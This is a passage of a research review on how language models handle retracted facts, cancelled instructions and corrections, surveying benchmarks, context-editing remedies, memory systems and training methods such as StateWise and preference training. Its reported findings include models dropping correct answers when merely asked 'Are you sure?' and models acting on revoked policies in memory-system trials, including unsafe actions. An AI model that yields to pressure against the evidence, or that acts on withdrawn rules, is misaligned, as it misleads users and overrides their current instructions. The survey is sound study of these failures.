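Asking the same question twice may also suggest that the first answer was wrong. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, DeepSeek's model abandoned many correct answers when asked only "Are you sure?" Park and colleagues don't report scores for repeating the question without withdrawing a premise. Those scores would show how much of the overreaction comes from the repetition. Some FOLIO cases come close to this comparison because the withdrawn premise has nothing to do with the conclusion, and the models often changed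 their answers in those cases too.

### A retraction just before the question

The retraction in these tests is short and explicit, and the question follows it in the same message, which probably helps the models act on it. Park and colleagues tested only this placement (depth 0), where a retraction should have its greatest effect. In Dokme and Heck's tests, a new value had lost its advantage over the old one four turns after the change.

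Retracting a fact promptly does not stop it from influencing people. But the students in the warehouse experiment read the rest of the story and did a ten-minute task between the correction and the questions, while in the model tests no text came between the two.

Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because equally immediate retractions had different effects on different problems. In the priority puzzle, Qwen3-14B nearly always abandoned B, even when B was right. On bAbI, it correctly answered 88.8% of the questions whose answer should have stayed the same after the retraction, but 56.2% of those whose answer should have changed.

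A tester could put unrelated questions between the withdrawal and the repeated question. If B's priority regained its influence as the conversation went on, models would answer B more often. Their scores would rise on cases where B is still correct and fall on cases where the answer should change, whereas a general loss of accuracy would lower both scores.

The earlier example of the warehouse closure and the fall in March sales would test continued influence more directly. A new story is better than the original warehouse fire story, because models' training data probably includes that experiment and its results.

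### Recognising an update without applying it

*DERELAB* (2026) comes closer to the typical pattern of continued influence. The benchmark tests defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a previously reasonable conclusion. Some models correctly labelled how an update affected a conclusion but then, in the same turn, gave a judgement that did not fit the label. *DERELAB* calls this a "know-but-don't-output pattern".

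Confirmation bias, a tendency to keep an earlier belief despite contrary evidence, also appeared on the benchmark in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The number of significant results does not show how strong the bias was, because with roughly 9,000 to 12,000 scored turns per model, even a tiny effect can reach significance. One model's gap of 0.008 was negligible but still significant (*p* = 0.015).

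These errors go in the opposite direction from most of those that Park and colleagues found, possibly because the kind of update differed. The *DERELAB* problems include exceptions and conflicts between sources, so the new information often competes with the old, whereas Park and colleagues withdrew a fact without replacing it. A model might give too little weight to new evidence and still overreact when a user withdraws something.

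A false claim can also remain in circulation after models stop endorsing it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles over five rounds from a mixture of true and false accounts. From the third round, one set of writers received the models' previous articles as part of their material, and another set received outside material instead. By the last round, compared with using outside material, reusing the models' articles had raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points and lowered the share endorsing it by 8.33 points.

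Evidence of arson had a similar effect on Johnson and Seifert's students, who relied less on the paint but kept mentioning it. In a chat, a model might write that the warehouse closure was "reported but disputed", which would leave the closure in the context for its next reply. But Liu's experiment included no retractions, and the fresh material in every round contained three false accounts for every true one. When Liu removed the false details from the earlier articles, later articles repeated the errors about as often, presumably because the fresh material still supplied them.

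### Blocking attention to the first answer

A model's first answer stays in the context after a retraction and might influence its second answer. To test this in nine of the ten models, Park and colleagues stopped the last position in the input, where the model starts to predict its reply, from attending to the first answer or to the original evidence. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

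| Problems | Should stay: first answer blocked | Should stay: evidence blocked | Should change: first answer blocked | Should change: evidence blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | +0.9 | –12.3 | –1.1 | –0.3 |
| FOLIO | 0.0 | +0.2 | –1.4 | 0.0 |
| ProofWriter | –4.3 | –1.9 | –1.1 | +1.8 |
| bAbI | –9.0 | –7.4 | –16.4 | –25.1 |

When the answer needed to change, blocking the first answer did not help on average on any of the four sets, though it should have if the first answer were holding the models back. But the averages combine opposite effects. In the priority puzzle, when the answer should stay the same, blocking the first answer raised Qwen3-4B's score by 22 points and lowered Gemma 3 4B's by 18.

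The test could easily have missed an influence. It blocked the first answer at only one position, so the model could still pick it up indirectly, through the positions of the withdrawal and the repeated question. The words that the model generated after the first one could also attend to everything. The comparison runs also used different software and separately generated first answers, so Park and colleagues do not treat the changes as causal effects. In a second version with matching first answers, blocking the first answer changed average accuracy by less than 3 points everywhere except on bAbI.

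The test also does not show what the withdrawn fact itself contributed, because blocking the evidence hid both the withdrawn fact and the surviving facts. Blocking only "B has priority" would be closer to Dokme and Heck's test, which blocked only the old mention of a value.

### Resistance to correction

Other studies have found that models change their answers too little. The repair study mentioned above also challenged models' wrong answers to mathematics problems. GPT-4o kept 72–73% of its wrong answers to solvable problems, depending on the wording of the challenge, and Microsoft's Phi-4 kept 75–82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 57–59%, but of only about 50 wrong answers. DeepSeek's model, by contrast, corrected 62–70% of its errors.

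This is weak evidence that models resist retractions, because the simulated user never withdrew a fact or supplied the right answer. The user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its specific answer, or suggested 36, which was wrong for every solvable problem. A model that kept its answer may have been unable to find a better one.

The results on the unsolvable problems were closer to the pattern in *DERELAB*. About 60% of GPT-4o's wrong answers mentioned the flaw in the question but still gave a number. That figure is approximate because the classifier that identified these mentions was only 75% accurate.

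In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) did supply correct answers, but from simulated peers instead of a user. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw six peers' answers, and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six were right, the share of wrong answers that became correct rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

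The comparison exaggerates the asymmetry because the right answer already leads the most popular wrong answer by two votes at baseline. Unanimous correct peers increase that lead to six, a change of four votes, while unanimous wrong peers turn it into a deficit of six, a change of eight. Comparing the final rates is fairer.

| Model | Correct answers lost when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers were right |
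|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Three models were still easier to mislead than to correct, while Qwen2.5-7B followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may explain some of the remaining gap, since the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons, which Qu and colleagues compare with the finding that people often keep a false belief when a correction comes without an explanation.

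Step-by-step reasoning made the models less likely to accept a correct answer from their peers, but it helped in the priority puzzle. One difference is that Qu and colleagues' models reasoned before both answers, so an argument for the first answer was already in the context. Park and colleagues' models reasoned only before the second. A written argument for a wrong conclusion may therefore be harder to overcome than the conclusion alone, though no one has compared the two directly.

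### Accepting a correction and then going back

Both Park and colleagues' study and the repair study recorded only one answer after the retraction or challenge, so they could detect resistance to a correction but not a later return to the error.

Qu and colleagues could detect whether models reverted because, in one condition, they asked the models to reconsider the conversation and answer a third time. When all the peers had been right, 52.7% of initially wrong answers ended up correct without this extra step, but only 33.4% did with it. This is a net loss of more than a third of the corrections, mainly because models went back to their first answers.

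The models did return to an error here, but after a request to reconsider, which invites them to change their answer. Users complain about errors that return after an ordinary question, such as one about train times. The extra step also undid harmful changes. When all the peers had been wrong, it cut the share of correct answers that ended up wrong from 63.9% to 41.2%. The models were more likely to reverse a harmful change than a helpful one, so the extra step did not simply restore errors.

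### What the model treats as true

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, looked inside models to find out why they stand by wrong answers. They define retraction as a model taking back its own answer without prompting. A model might wrongly name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, for example, although it gives a different birthplace when asked separately. Llama 3.1 8B took back 26% of such errors on one set of questions and 15% on another. The other two models took back between 1.5% and 13%.

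Yang and Jia trained a probe on unrelated questions to detect whether a model internally represented an answer as correct. The probe predicted well whether the model would retract an answer, but poorly whether the answer was true. Pushing the internal state towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones, while pushing it towards "correct" nearly eliminated retractions. This is good evidence that the internal signal causally influences retraction.

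One effect was on whether the model kept writing. On the first set of questions, Llama usually stopped right after answering. When Yang and Jia added "is" after the name, so that it had to continue, Llama took back 57% of its errors instead of 26%.

The signal also changed the information the model took from its earlier answer. Yang and Jia copied parts of the attention calculation from a run pushed towards "incorrect" into a normal run that included the added "is". Copying the attention weights raised retractions of wrong answers only from 57% to 59%, but copying the values raised them to 98%. The amount of attention the answer received therefore mattered much less than the information stored about it. The competition formula covers only the weights, so it may leave out part of the reason an old conclusion persists.

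The contrary knowledge in these experiments came from training, not from a user's correction. But a model's failure to act on what it can state when asked resembles the retrieval failure proposed to explain continued influence. Unlike Yang and Jia's intervention, a user's retraction cannot change the values stored for the earlier claim.

The same kind of probe could show whether a model resists a retraction or accepts it and later returns to the old conclusion. A tester would apply the probe to a conclusion before the user retracts the supporting fact, immediately afterwards, and several turns later. If the model resists the retraction, the signal should stay near "correct" throughout. If the retraction works but its effect fades, the signal should drop and later recover. If the model returns to the old conclusion while the signal stays low, something else must be the cause, such as copying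 an earlier reply.

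## Remedies that change what the model reads

During a conversation, a user can usually only add text, but the chat software can also rearrange or delete text before the model reads it. Both accounts predict that deleting the old text will help, but their predictions differ for most of the text a user or developer might add.

### Telling the model to forget or think again

Instructions to forget work well in people, so Wang and Sun tried them on models. They inserted each instruction 120 updates before the question, after most of the old values but before most of the final ones. With 100 updates per key, telling models to forget all earlier updates to a key raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and lowered it for GPT-4.1 mini. Telling models to pay close attention to the next updates, or announcing a new session, did little better.

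The instruction to forget also made wrong answers cluster around the values just before it, but only for the keys it named. Competition could explain this, because the instruction repeats the key's name close to those old values and may make them easier to retrieve.

Wang and Sun also asked models to work out where in the text the answer would be. The models correctly replied that it was at the end, but they were no better at finding it. This differs from continued influence, because the models could know that the last value counted without knowing what it was.

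Wang and Sun did improve accuracy by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values and the assistant answered with made-up ones. A new user message then introduced the remaining updates. With 150 updates per key, Gemini 2.0 Flash became as accurate as it was with 30 to 45 without the exchange. The old updates were still in the context, but they interfered less when the conversation made them look like part of a finished task.

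The reset was far from complete. Models still made errors after it, even though fewer than three updates per key followed on average, and medium-sized and large models normally made no errors with so few. A reset also encourages a model to ignore everything before it, including rules that still apply. In the sales example, the model might drop the word limit along with the dollars.

Park and colleagues tested whether asking a model to reconsider helps after a user withdraws a fact. When the answer should have stayed the same, asking five models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points across four sets of problems, ranging from a gain of 8.6 points on the priority puzzle to a loss of 0.8 on FOLIO. A general request to be accurate raised the average by 1.4 points, so mentioning the evidence accounted for less than 2 points of the gain. Asking models to verify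 their previous answer raised accuracy by 0.8 points when the answer should have stayed the same and lowered it by 1.7 when it should have changed.

Such requests don't remove or replace the withdrawn claim, and neither account makes a firm prediction about them. Having the model write a short reason before answering, as in the comparison described earlier, helped much more.

### Adding a note about the withdrawal

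On the same programming tasks, Zhu compared several ways to reinforce a cancelled request. In each conversation, the user asked Qwen3-8B for several helper functions and then cancelled one. The table shows how often the model still defined the cancelled function.

| Change to the conversation | Relapse |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Added an irrelevant note about document numbers | 14.0% |
| Added a note that the user had withdrawn the requirement | 8.7% |
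| Added a note that the function was unnecessary and the program should have no other extra helpers | 4.7% |
| Replaced the whole conversation with a list of current requirements | 0% |

The irrelevant note was about as long as the others and did not help, so the gains came from the content of the notes. The plain withdrawal note produced a modest gain of 4.8 points (plausible range 1.3 to 8.5), which was borderline under a stricter statistical test. This note named the cancelled function again, which should increase competition, but it also linked the function to its withdrawal in a single sentence. In people, that kind of link can make a reminder of the old answer helpful.

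The second note only loosely resembles the alternative explanations that make corrections more effective in people, because removing an empty function leaves no gap to fill. The note supplied a general rule about which functions to write, something the old request had also specified. This fits interference better than the mental-model account. The note may also have worked simply because it was a broader prohibition, and Zhu treats the difference between the two notes as exploratory.

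Both accounts predict the success of the last remedy, which removes the old request from the context. Qwen3-8B never relapsed in 378 usable programs written this way, or in 2,968 programs in a separate experiment. But 6.0% of its outputs could not be read as code, compared with 0.2% when Zhu left the conversation unchanged. Its average score also fell by 3.4 points, whereas adding a note lowered the score by at most 1.3. If every unreadable output were counted as a relapse, replacing the conversation would still have led to fewer relapses than leaving it unchanged, but not fewer than adding the second note. Zhu's full system also used about 1.5 times as many tokens per task.

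Checking the result afterwards worked almost as well. In another comparison, software tested each program and let the model try again if it found a problem. The relapse rate was 25.0% when the tests didn't cover the withdrawal, 2.5% when they did and the software could report the violation, and zero when the model had received only the current requirements. Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to detect the relapse, which is easy with a named function but much harder with, say, an April plan that depends on a warehouse having closed without mentioning it.

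### Listing the rules

Varshney and Yadav left the conversation in place and put a list of rules before every user message. Their software compiled each list from the scripted changes, so the lists were always correct. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in 300 conversations.

| List before each message | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.799 | 0.130 |
| Current rules only | 0.877 | 0.148 |
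| Current rules, plus withdrawn rules marked "do not follow" | 0.871 | 0.380 |

Listing the current rules raised persistence, as the competition account predicts. The share of conversations with no broken rules and no relapses rose from 29% to 39%, and it also rose in a repeat with Llama and in a test with Qwen2.5-7B. Relapse hardly changed in any of these tests, possibly because many withdrawn rules have no replacement. For example, repeating the word limit gives the model nothing to write in place of a cancelled closing line.

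Adding the withdrawn rules nearly tripled relapse. In a second set of 240 conversations, the relapse rate was 0.333 with the longer list and 0.110 with no list. This is the sharpest contrast with people, who usually rely less on a false claim when the correction repeats it. The result also goes against the mental-model account, which predicts that naming the old rule will help, though that account hardly applies to formatting rules that don't explain anything.

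Zhu's note also named the withdrawn requirement, yet it reduced relapse. Repetition may explain the difference. The note appeared once, while the list came before every message, so a rule withdrawn early in an eight-turn conversation could appear in the context many more times. Psychologists advise repeating a false claim only once when correcting it, and this may be good practice with models too.

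The reminders also differed in form. Zhu's note stated the requirement and its withdrawal together, while in the list only a heading marked the withdrawn rules as invalid. A withdrawn rule read without its heading would have looked like an ordinary instruction, much as a person may remember a false claim but not the tag that marks it as false.

The studies also used different models and different kinds of rules, so these explanations are still guesses. A tester could give one model the same withdrawn rules either under a heading or in separate sentences, and either once or before every message. If only the repeated versions did harm, the problem would be the number of mentions. If the heading did harm even when it appeared once, the wording would matter more.

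Asking a model to keep its own list of rules can make it perform worse. When Varshney and Yadav told an untrained Llama 3.1 8B to write down the current and withdrawn rules before each reply, persistence fell from 0.793 to 0.587, relapse rose from 0.109 to 0.162, and the share of fully successful conversations fell from 27.5% to 8.8%.

Only 0.3% of the model's lists were correct. The rest left out rules, confused one kind with another, or included rules the user had never given. The section for withdrawn rules was always empty, so the extra relapses cannot have come from naming those rules. The errors in the lists probably misled the model, because they entered the context just before the reply.

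Stronger models may keep more accurate lists, but accuracy alone would not be enough, because the models in Kruthof's study often broke constraints they had just restated correctly.

### Repeating everything or starting again

Laban and colleagues tested two kinds of repetition in conversations where a user reveals a task piece by piece. The user either recapped all the pieces in a final message or repeated all the earlier pieces each time they added a new one. The table shows average scores on four kinds of task.

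| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Earlier pieces repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss, though some of that may be due to the extra attempt it gave the model. Repeating the pieces at every turn recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Repetition is the more realistic remedy, because software can't know in advance which message will be the last.

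The recap contained the same information as the single message with all the pieces, but scores after the recap were 18 points lower for GPT-4o mini and 14 points lower for GPT-4o. The main difference was that the recap followed the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. Restating the task therefore helped, but less than giving it to the model without that history.

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message. They suggest having the model write this message in the old conversation, with a request such as "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far". Their results support starting a new conversation more strongly than having the model write the message, because the single messages that succeeded contained the pieces of the user's own request, not a summary the model wrote after getting lost.

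*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a method in which a separate model works out the task from the user's messages alone, then checks the assistant's replies against it. If the model finds a problem, it can replace the conversation with the task and a record of the work it judged correct. In tests on difficult examples from Laban and colleagues' tasks, the success rate on programming problems rose from 15.8% to 64.4%. These tests regenerated only the last reply.

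The assistant's replies had to be hidden from the separate model while it extracted the task. When it could see them, results on two of three kinds of task were worse than with no intervention. Results still fell short when it was told to ignore the replies. A faithful summary of the whole conversation also did worse than the method, even with more computation. A model that has misunderstood a user may therefore carry the misunderstanding into its summary, and then into the new conversation.

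Because the users in these tests only add details, the results mainly show how a model's own earlier answers make its later ones worse. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 examined 150 real conversations and identified this problem in about 14% of turns, which is a rough estimate of how common it is. In one conversation, the user moved a story to a new location and the model confused the new location with the old one.

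*Agentic Context Management* reports that deleting all the model's replies reduced success to 0% on tasks where the results of software tools appeared only in those replies. The more careful method avoided this failure, but no version of it did better than leaving the conversation unchanged. It also wasn't very selective. On Laban and colleagues' tasks, it flagged a problem in 94–99% of the turns it examined, and most of the correct facts that the researchers had planted in earlier replies were lost after a reset.

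### Repairing one misunderstanding

Restarting throws away good information along with bad, so another approach is to find and remove only the mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a method called Loci for conversations in which an assistant has misread something the user said. In the paper's example, a user wants a flight "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. The mistake becomes apparent only when the user rejects a flight the assistant proposes.

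Loci treats each thing the assistant has recorded as a condition that rules out some of the possible flights. After a rejection, it estimates how likely each condition is to have ruled out the right flight. This estimate is the total probability of the flights the condition excludes, and a flight that conflicts with fewer conditions gets a higher probability.

Suppose three equally likely flights remain, two of which conflict only with the recorded departure time and one only with the recorded price. The departure time then has a 2/3 chance of being the mistake, and the price a 1/3 chance. The software deletes a condition if this chance is high, asks the user to confirm it if the chance is middling, and otherwise leaves it in place.

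Morosini and colleagues tested this in guessing games in which Llama 3.1 8B asked questions to identify an animal, food, object or place. The table shows the average number of further exchanges the model needed after a wrong guess.

| Recovery method | Further exchanges |
|---|---|
| Start again | 41.8 |
| Check the recorded answers, latest first | 20.2 |
| Check the recorded answers, using Loci's scores | 12.0 |
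| Delete, check or keep answers, using Loci's scores | 8.1 |

Llama was poor at diagnosing its own mistakes. Using Loci's scores to choose which recorded answers to check, rather than letting Llama choose, cut the number of exchanges needed for recovery by 41%. This agrees with the earlier finding that a model extracts the task less reliably when it has access to the assistant's replies.

Starting again did badly here because it discarded every correct answer, and the model could make the same mistake twice. It did much better against Loci on dialogues about bookings, where one question was enough to recover each lost requirement. It took an average of 3.2 exchanges on those dialogues, compared with 2.6 for Loci. Restarting is therefore much less of a setback when the user can simply restate everything.

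Loci would suit the user on OpenAI's forum whose assistant kept returning to an earlier interpretation, if the software could list the possible interpretations. It wouldn't suit a user who switches from dollars to euros, because it assumes the user's goal never changes and so could treat a change of mind as a misreading of an earlier message.

### Memory systems that keep withdrawn facts

Some assistants save facts and retrieve them in later conversations, so starting a new conversation does not always remove the old text. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems that developers use for this. They stored an old policy and its replacement in each system, asked an ordinary question, and gave a model whatever facts the system returned. In one example, the old policy allowed a single reviewer to approve a software release and the new one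 did not.

Several systems mark an old fact as invalid without deleting it. When Shen and colleagues stored a policy already marked invalid, two systems still returned it, though one did so only because the researchers had switched off its usual filter. Both ranked the old policy above the new one in all nine scenarios. Across nine models, the old policy led to an unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the models to disregard outdated facts lowered that rate only to 37.2%, while filtering out the invalid facts before the models read them lowered it to zero.

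The instruction was unlikely to work because the model received only the text of each fact, without its date or any mark showing whether it was invalid. Underwood's idea that people lose track of which response came last fits this case better than it fits an ordinary chat, because these memory systems removed the order of the messages.

Stating the current rule in the prompt seems to help. Models took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials where the prompt did not forbid it, and in 12.9% where it did. But the two groups of trials used different scenarios, and models would probably have refused some of the forbidden actions anyway, such as deleting audit logs.

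Filtering works only if the system has recorded the withdrawal. When Shen and colleagues described the change of policy in ordinary text, as a user would, three of the five systems marked the old policy invalid in none of the nine scenarios. The other two marked it invalid in four and six scenarios.

Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that also looks for contradictions between the returned facts and withholds the older one. In one system that had not recorded any withdrawals, the guard reduced unsafe actions from 24 in 810 trials to none. In another, it reduced them only from 364 to 315, and it sometimes withheld current facts by mistake.

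### Advice for users

For a simple request to a strong current model, one clear correction is usually enough. The steps below are for long or complicated conversations and for cases where the old behaviour has come back.

The best-supported remedy is to start a new conversation and give all the current requirements in one message. For the sales report, this could be "Write the June sales report in euros, in under 100 words, with a table and a title in capitals." The message doesn't need to mention dollars. The user should write it from their own notes or earlier messages, or carefully check any summary the model provides, and should include any figures or text the model still needs. Several experiments support removing the old conversation, though many of them used small or older models. Editing the original request, where the application allows it, should have a similar effect if it also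 removes the later replies, but these experiments did not test it.

Moderate evidence supports restating all the current requirements when requesting the next piece of work in the same conversation. This helped in two sets of experiments, but less than starting a new conversation, and it did not reliably stop models from following withdrawn rules.

Withdrawing a rule may work better if the user also says what the model should do instead. "End the report after the table" gives clearer guidance than "Drop the thank-you line." The direct evidence for this comes from one small model writing code. Saying "use euros, not dollars" once is probably fine, but a growing list of things not to do could lead the model to do some of them again.

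Telling a model to forget, ignore or reconsider something has the weakest support. Asking for a short explanation before the answer is more useful if the user has withdrawn a fact that other conclusions may depend on.

If an assistant saves memories between conversations, the user should delete or edit the outdated entry. Adding a correction beside it may leave both versions saved, and the assistant could retrieve the old one without any sign that it is out of date.

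## Remedies that train the model

Developers, unlike users, can train the model further. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. Most of the methods below leave stale content in the context and are meant to reduce its effect.

### Learning to keep track of the rules

Without training, Llama 3.1 8B could not keep an accurate list of its own rules. Varshney and Yadav developed a training method, StateWise, to teach it to do so. They began with supervised training, which makes the model more likely to produce a set of example replies. The roughly 9,200 examples covered three tasks: following a single instruction, summarising a conversation as a list of current and withdrawn rules, and replying when given a correct list.

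For the next round, the model wrote a list and then a reply at each turn of new conversations. Software kept a turn only if the list was exactly right and the reply obeyed every current rule without relapsing. The model then trained on the 9,920 turns that passed.

The table shows results on two sets of conversations. The first used only types of rule from the training, while 6 of the 18 types in the second were new. The preference stage came last.

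| Rules | Training | Correct lists | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | None | – | 0.795 | 0.110 |
| Familiar | Supervised | 92% | 0.937 | 0.258 |
| Familiar | Supervised, then preference | 89% | 0.904 | 0.042 |
| Some new | None | – | 0.799 | 0.130 |
| Some new | Supervised | 51% | 0.853 | 0.246 |
| Some new | Supervised, then preference | 50% | 0.834 | 0.094 |

Supervised training improved persistence but roughly doubled relapse. Relapse was just as high when the model learned to list only current rules (0.276) or to write no list at all (0.277), so naming the withdrawn rules in the lists did not cause the increase. Even practice on single instructions raised relapse to 0.164. The model seems to have become better at obeying any instruction in the context, including those the user had withdrawn. In Qwen2.5-7B, supervised training left relapse almost unchanged, moving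 it from 0.230 to 0.220.

Discarding the relapses from the training data did not prevent this. The training included thousands of good replies, but nothing in it directly made a relapsing reply less likely.

### Learning from pairs of replies

Preference training takes two replies to the same conversation and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Varshney and Yadav used pairs in which the model itself had generated both replies. The better reply in each pair passed every check. The worse reply followed a withdrawn rule in about 70% of the pairs and broke a current rule in the rest.

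For each pair, training reduces the quantity

–log σ(0.1 × (*c* – *r*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>–*x*</sup>).

Here *c* is the change in the log-probability of the better reply since this stage began, and *r* is the same change for the worse reply. The quantity falls if *c* goes up or *r* goes down, whereas supervised training rewards only a rise in *c*. This short stage used 931 pairs and 59 weight updates, and took 17 minutes on two processors.

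Varshney and Yadav then varied the pairs to find what made the difference. These results come from the conversations with some new rules.

| Pairs used | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.246 |
| The same pairs, with half the labels swapped | 0.849 | 0.242 |
| Only pairs about current rules | 0.881 | 0.284 |
| Only pairs about relapse | 0.827 | 0.142 |
| Both kinds | 0.834 | 0.094 |

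Swapping half the labels removed the benefit, so extra training on the same conversations was not enough to produce it. Training only on pairs about current rules made relapse worse, as practice on single instructions had. Pairs about relapse produced most of the improvement. Adding the other pairs helped further, though this also made the training set larger.

Much of the fall in relapse from 0.246 to 0.094 came from undoing the damage done by the supervised rounds. Compared with the untrained model, relapse fell from 0.130 to 0.094. The same comparison shows a fall from 0.124 to 0.097 in a second training run, which could be chance, and from 0.230 to 0.144 in Qwen2.5-7B, which is a clear improvement. Applying preference training directly to an untrained model would show whether the supervised rounds are needed.

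The training also made Llama worse at following other instructions. Its score on IFEval, a test of single instructions, fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. On Multi-IF, where users keep adding rules and never withdraw any, its score at the third turn fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Most of this loss had already appeared after the supervised rounds. Averaging the weights of the trained and untrained models raised the IFEval score to 70.6% and the Multi-IF score to 40.7%, but relapse also rose, to 0.152.

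### Knowing a rule is withdrawn and still following it

StateWise comes close to the strict test proposed earlier for the sales report, where the model must name the current currency before writing the amounts. After supervised training, Llama often listed a rule as withdrawn and then followed it. Its lists for familiar rules were wrong on only about 8% of turns, probably too few to explain why it relapsed on 26% of withdrawn rules. With some new rules, the lists were wrong about half the time, yet the model relapsed no more often. Preference training then greatly reduced relapse without making the lists more accurate.

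This model can therefore correctly identify a rule as withdrawn and still follow it. This resembles continued influence more than failed recall, although the mental-model explanation of that effect still doesn't fit formatting rules. Competition could also occur after the model has written a correct list, because it must again either follow or ignore the old rule as it writes the reply.

### Learning from a clean version of the task

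A model usually does better when it gets a whole task in one message, so it can act as its own teacher. Chen and colleagues use this in a method called Intent-OPSD, which makes two copies of a model. The student gets the whole dialogue, and the teacher gets one message containing only the current task. In the onion example, if the user suggests two bags and then rejects the idea, the teacher gets a question about four bags. If the user accepts the idea, the teacher gets a question about two.

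The student writes the final answer. At each token, the software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token, and adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights don't change, and only the student is needed after training.

The table shows average accuracy for four models on four kinds of task. Ordinary fine-tuning here means supervised training on the teacher's correct answers, using the same dialogues.

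| Conversation | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 46.1% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Neutral questions | 42.7% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Accepted change | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
| Rejected change | 31.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Average | 40.3% | 47.4% | 51.1% |

Models trained with Intent-OPSD scored an average of 10.8 points higher than the untrained models and 3.7 points higher than models given ordinary fine-tuning. But the largest gain came in conversations where the user never proposed a change, and the gap between those and conversations with a rejected change grew from 14.6 points to 20.9. The training made models better at tasks spread over several turns, but there is little sign that it helped them set aside a rejected proposal. Qwen3-8B got worse at this in mathematics, falling from 38% to 23%.

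After four rejected proposals, Intent-OPSD scored 35.2% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 38.6%, compared with 26.8% for the untrained models. But ordinary fine-tuning gained only 2 points on accepted changes. Neither method taught the models to follow the user's acceptances and rejections equally well.

### Training on cleaned histories

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses stale content from another source, the model's own earlier replies. The method also compares the student model with a copy of itself. For replies before the last one, the copy sees the user's messages so far but none of the assistant's. For the final answer, it also sees a full statement of the task. A separate part of the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour on tasks given in one message.

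On tasks revealed a piece at a time, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 52.8% to 66.1%, while accuracy on complete instructions hardly changed (79.3% to 78.6%). Without the training on earlier replies, it reached 61.6%, so most of the gain came from training on the final answer. A reinforcement learning method from *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reached 57.6% in the same comparison. This second method rewards a reply for being correct and for being one the original model would probably give if it saw the whole task at once.

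Deleting the old replies also worked well. When Zheng and colleagues deleted them just before the untrained model's last reply, accuracy rose from 17% to 54% on tasks that require calling software functions and from 60% to 78% in mathematics. The gains were about 5 points in database queries and programming. For function calls, deletion may work better than training, which reached 47%, although the two tests used different scoring. But training lets the model still use earlier replies when they contain something it needs.

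The users in these tasks never changed their minds. If they had, the cleaned history would still have contained their old requests. In the sales example, cleaning would remove the first report but keep the instruction to use dollars.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models in a similar way in *Found in Conversation*, but first taught them to wait or ask for missing details instead of guessing. Llama 3.1 8B's score on mathematics problems revealed in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, about what the untrained model scored when it received all the pieces in one message. Telling the untrained model to wait lowered its score to 31.3%.

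They also tested the trained model on corrections, which the training had not included. The simulated user gave false values and corrected them later, for example by changing the price of a pair of shoes from $250 to $320. The model solved 69.5% of the problems, compared with 71.0% when the user made no mistakes. This is encouraging, but the test had only 20 problems, each repeated ten times. It also did not include the untrained model, so explicit corrections of this kind may have done little harm even without the training.

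### Practising retractions

Park and colleagues fine-tuned five models separately on each of their four sets of retraction problems, then tested them on new problems from the same set. They also tested whether training on the priority puzzle helped with the other three sets. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Problems | Same set: should stay | Same set: should change | Priority training: should stay | Priority training: should change |
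|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | +44.5 | +9.2 | – | – |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +2.3 | +6.0 | –3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +33.7 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +44.7 | +5.8 | +5.1 |

Training raised scores within a set far more than telling models to reconsider ever did, but little of the benefit carried over to other sets. Although the average changes were small, results varied widely between models. On FOLIO problems whose answer should stay the same, priority training raised Gemma 3 4B's score by 23 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 11.

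A model could solve the priority puzzle by learning to choose the highest score after every withdrawal, which always works there but doesn't help with a logic problem. After training, blocking attention to the evidence or the first answer usually made less difference than before. That would be consistent with shortcuts, but the models could also have reached the same information through other parts of the text. Park and colleagues leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence or only patterns specific to each task.

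### A method inspired by sleep

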